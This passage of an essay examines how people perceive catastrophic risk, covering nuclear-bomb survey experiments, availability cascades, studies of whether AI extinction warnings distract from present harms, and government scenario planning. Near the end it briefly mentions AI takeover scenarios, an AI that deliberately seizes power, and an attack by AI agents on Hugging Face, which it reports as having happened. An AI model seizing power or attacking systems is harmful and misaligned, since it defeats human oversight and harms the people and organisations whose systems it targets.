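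Part of this rise may reflect consistent views. Someone can believe that saving the soldiers justifies killing 100,000 civilians but not 2 million, and could not express that view until the smaller bomb was an option. Comparing the two groups after both had seen the same three options is more revealing. Of the people who had started with the smaller bomb, 32.2 percent chose a nuclear attack, compared with 40 percent of those who had started with the larger one. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and each group had more than a thousand people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Thinking about 2 million deaths first seems to have made 100,000 easier to accept.

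Both Kahn and his critics could cite this result. Kahn thought people were bad at telling large death tolls apart, and these participants reacted similarly to very different tolls until they saw them side by side. That supports putting the numbers in a table. But the comparison also made some people more willing to order the smaller massacre, and General Turgidson uses Kahn's heading to argue for that kind of choice in *Dr. Strangelove*. This is evidence for the callousness charge, though it comes from people answering an online survey rather than from strategists or their readers.

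The comparison affected people differently. Thirty-six people who had chosen the smaller bomb went back to choosing the ground war when they saw both bombs together, and some wrote that they had become more concerned about killing civilians.

Slovic and colleagues recommend simulations and stories that make the harm from nuclear weapons vivid to decision-makers. The experiment did not test this recommendation, and one result suggests a complication. About one person in seven chose the bomb when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, but more than one in five did when it mentioned just 100 soldiers who would otherwise die. Drawing attention to victims can therefore increase support for violence if the victims are on one's own side. A film about burned civilians in Iran might have a very different effect from a film about the soldiers.

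Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, speed up escalation and worsen the leaders' mental blind spots.

### How a warning spreads

These experiments study people one at a time, but most people hear about a danger because others are talking about it. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. The more often people hear a claim, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it. Some people who privately doubt it go along because they don't want to look ignorant or heartless. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump, where they thought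 public alarm in the late 1970s had gone well beyond the evidence of illness.

A cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so the number of people repeating a claim is poor evidence for it. After Coxon's resignation, Hubinger, Marks and Benton supported him for their own reasons, not just because of what they had heard. But they worked for the same company and had probably read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had studied the question separately. The politicians and journalists who then repeated the warning added publicity but almost no evidence.

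Social pressure can also keep people quiet. If researchers sound mad when they talk about extinction, those who worry about it will say little, and their silence will make the worry seem madder. Kahn made a similar complaint about subjects that respectable Victorians could not mention.

### Extinction and present harms

The distraction charge also depends on how people divide their attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show, among other things, that investment in AI and hype about it have grown, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction.

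Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. In two of the experiments, reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which in any case worried them more than catastrophe did.

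One result pointed the other way. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in June.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. It is less relevant to Lennard's complaint, which was about executives and lawmakers. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on faked videos, even if its members can worry about both. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

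### Who changes their mind about AI

A longer, more direct appeal can have a large effect, at least on the same evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But everyone had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so some may just have been going along with a persuasive speaker. Their estimates may also have drifted back within a week.

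Experts are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four short texts: a vivid extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a passage by Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but Field could not rule out chance, and the vivid extract had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that his text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

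Field thinks the experts had settled worldviews that a few pages could not shift. This is plausible and fits the small effect of *The Day After* on viewers' opinions. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### From the laboratory to the government

None of these studies tested senior officials making real decisions. The forecasters in Istanbul show that professional experience is not enough to prevent the conjunction fallacy. Officials have staff, time and rivals who want to prove them wrong, all of which those forecasters lacked. In a long debate, somebody will usually ask about each step separately, and questions of that kind reduced errors in the health survey. A president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning has none of this help and is in a position closer to that of the people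 who answered Slovic's survey.

Institutions can also make a mistake last much longer than it would in a laboratory, because a government may build its forces around a scenario and keep them for decades. Montgomery and Nelson cite the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which she considered very unlikely. Planning for that attack encouraged governments to keep missiles ready to launch at once, and this made an accidental war more likely.

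According to Montgomery and Nelson, Bill Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. The implausible plot doesn't make the spending a mistake, and Clinton may have had other reasons for it. They also describe a more useful fiction, a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter in which officials responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. It revealed that hospitals could not handle a sudden surge of patients and that state and federal officials would disagree about what to do. Those problems would matter in almost any epidemic, so the exercise was valuable even if nobody ever used smallpox as a weapon.

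Montgomery and Nelson advise governments to commission several scenarios, include some ordinary ones, and involve people who know the technology. They complain that the paperclip story draws attention away from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. The example is odd because the paperclip maximizer also deliberately seizes power.

Their advice to rewrite the future as little as possible is riskier. They would rule out scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods that do not yet exist, on sudden breakthroughs, or on organisations adopting AI unusually fast. This rule excludes a lot of nonsense, but in a fast-moving field it also excludes things that are about to happen. When they published it in November 2020, a story like the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face would probably have failed their test, yet the real attack came less than six years later.
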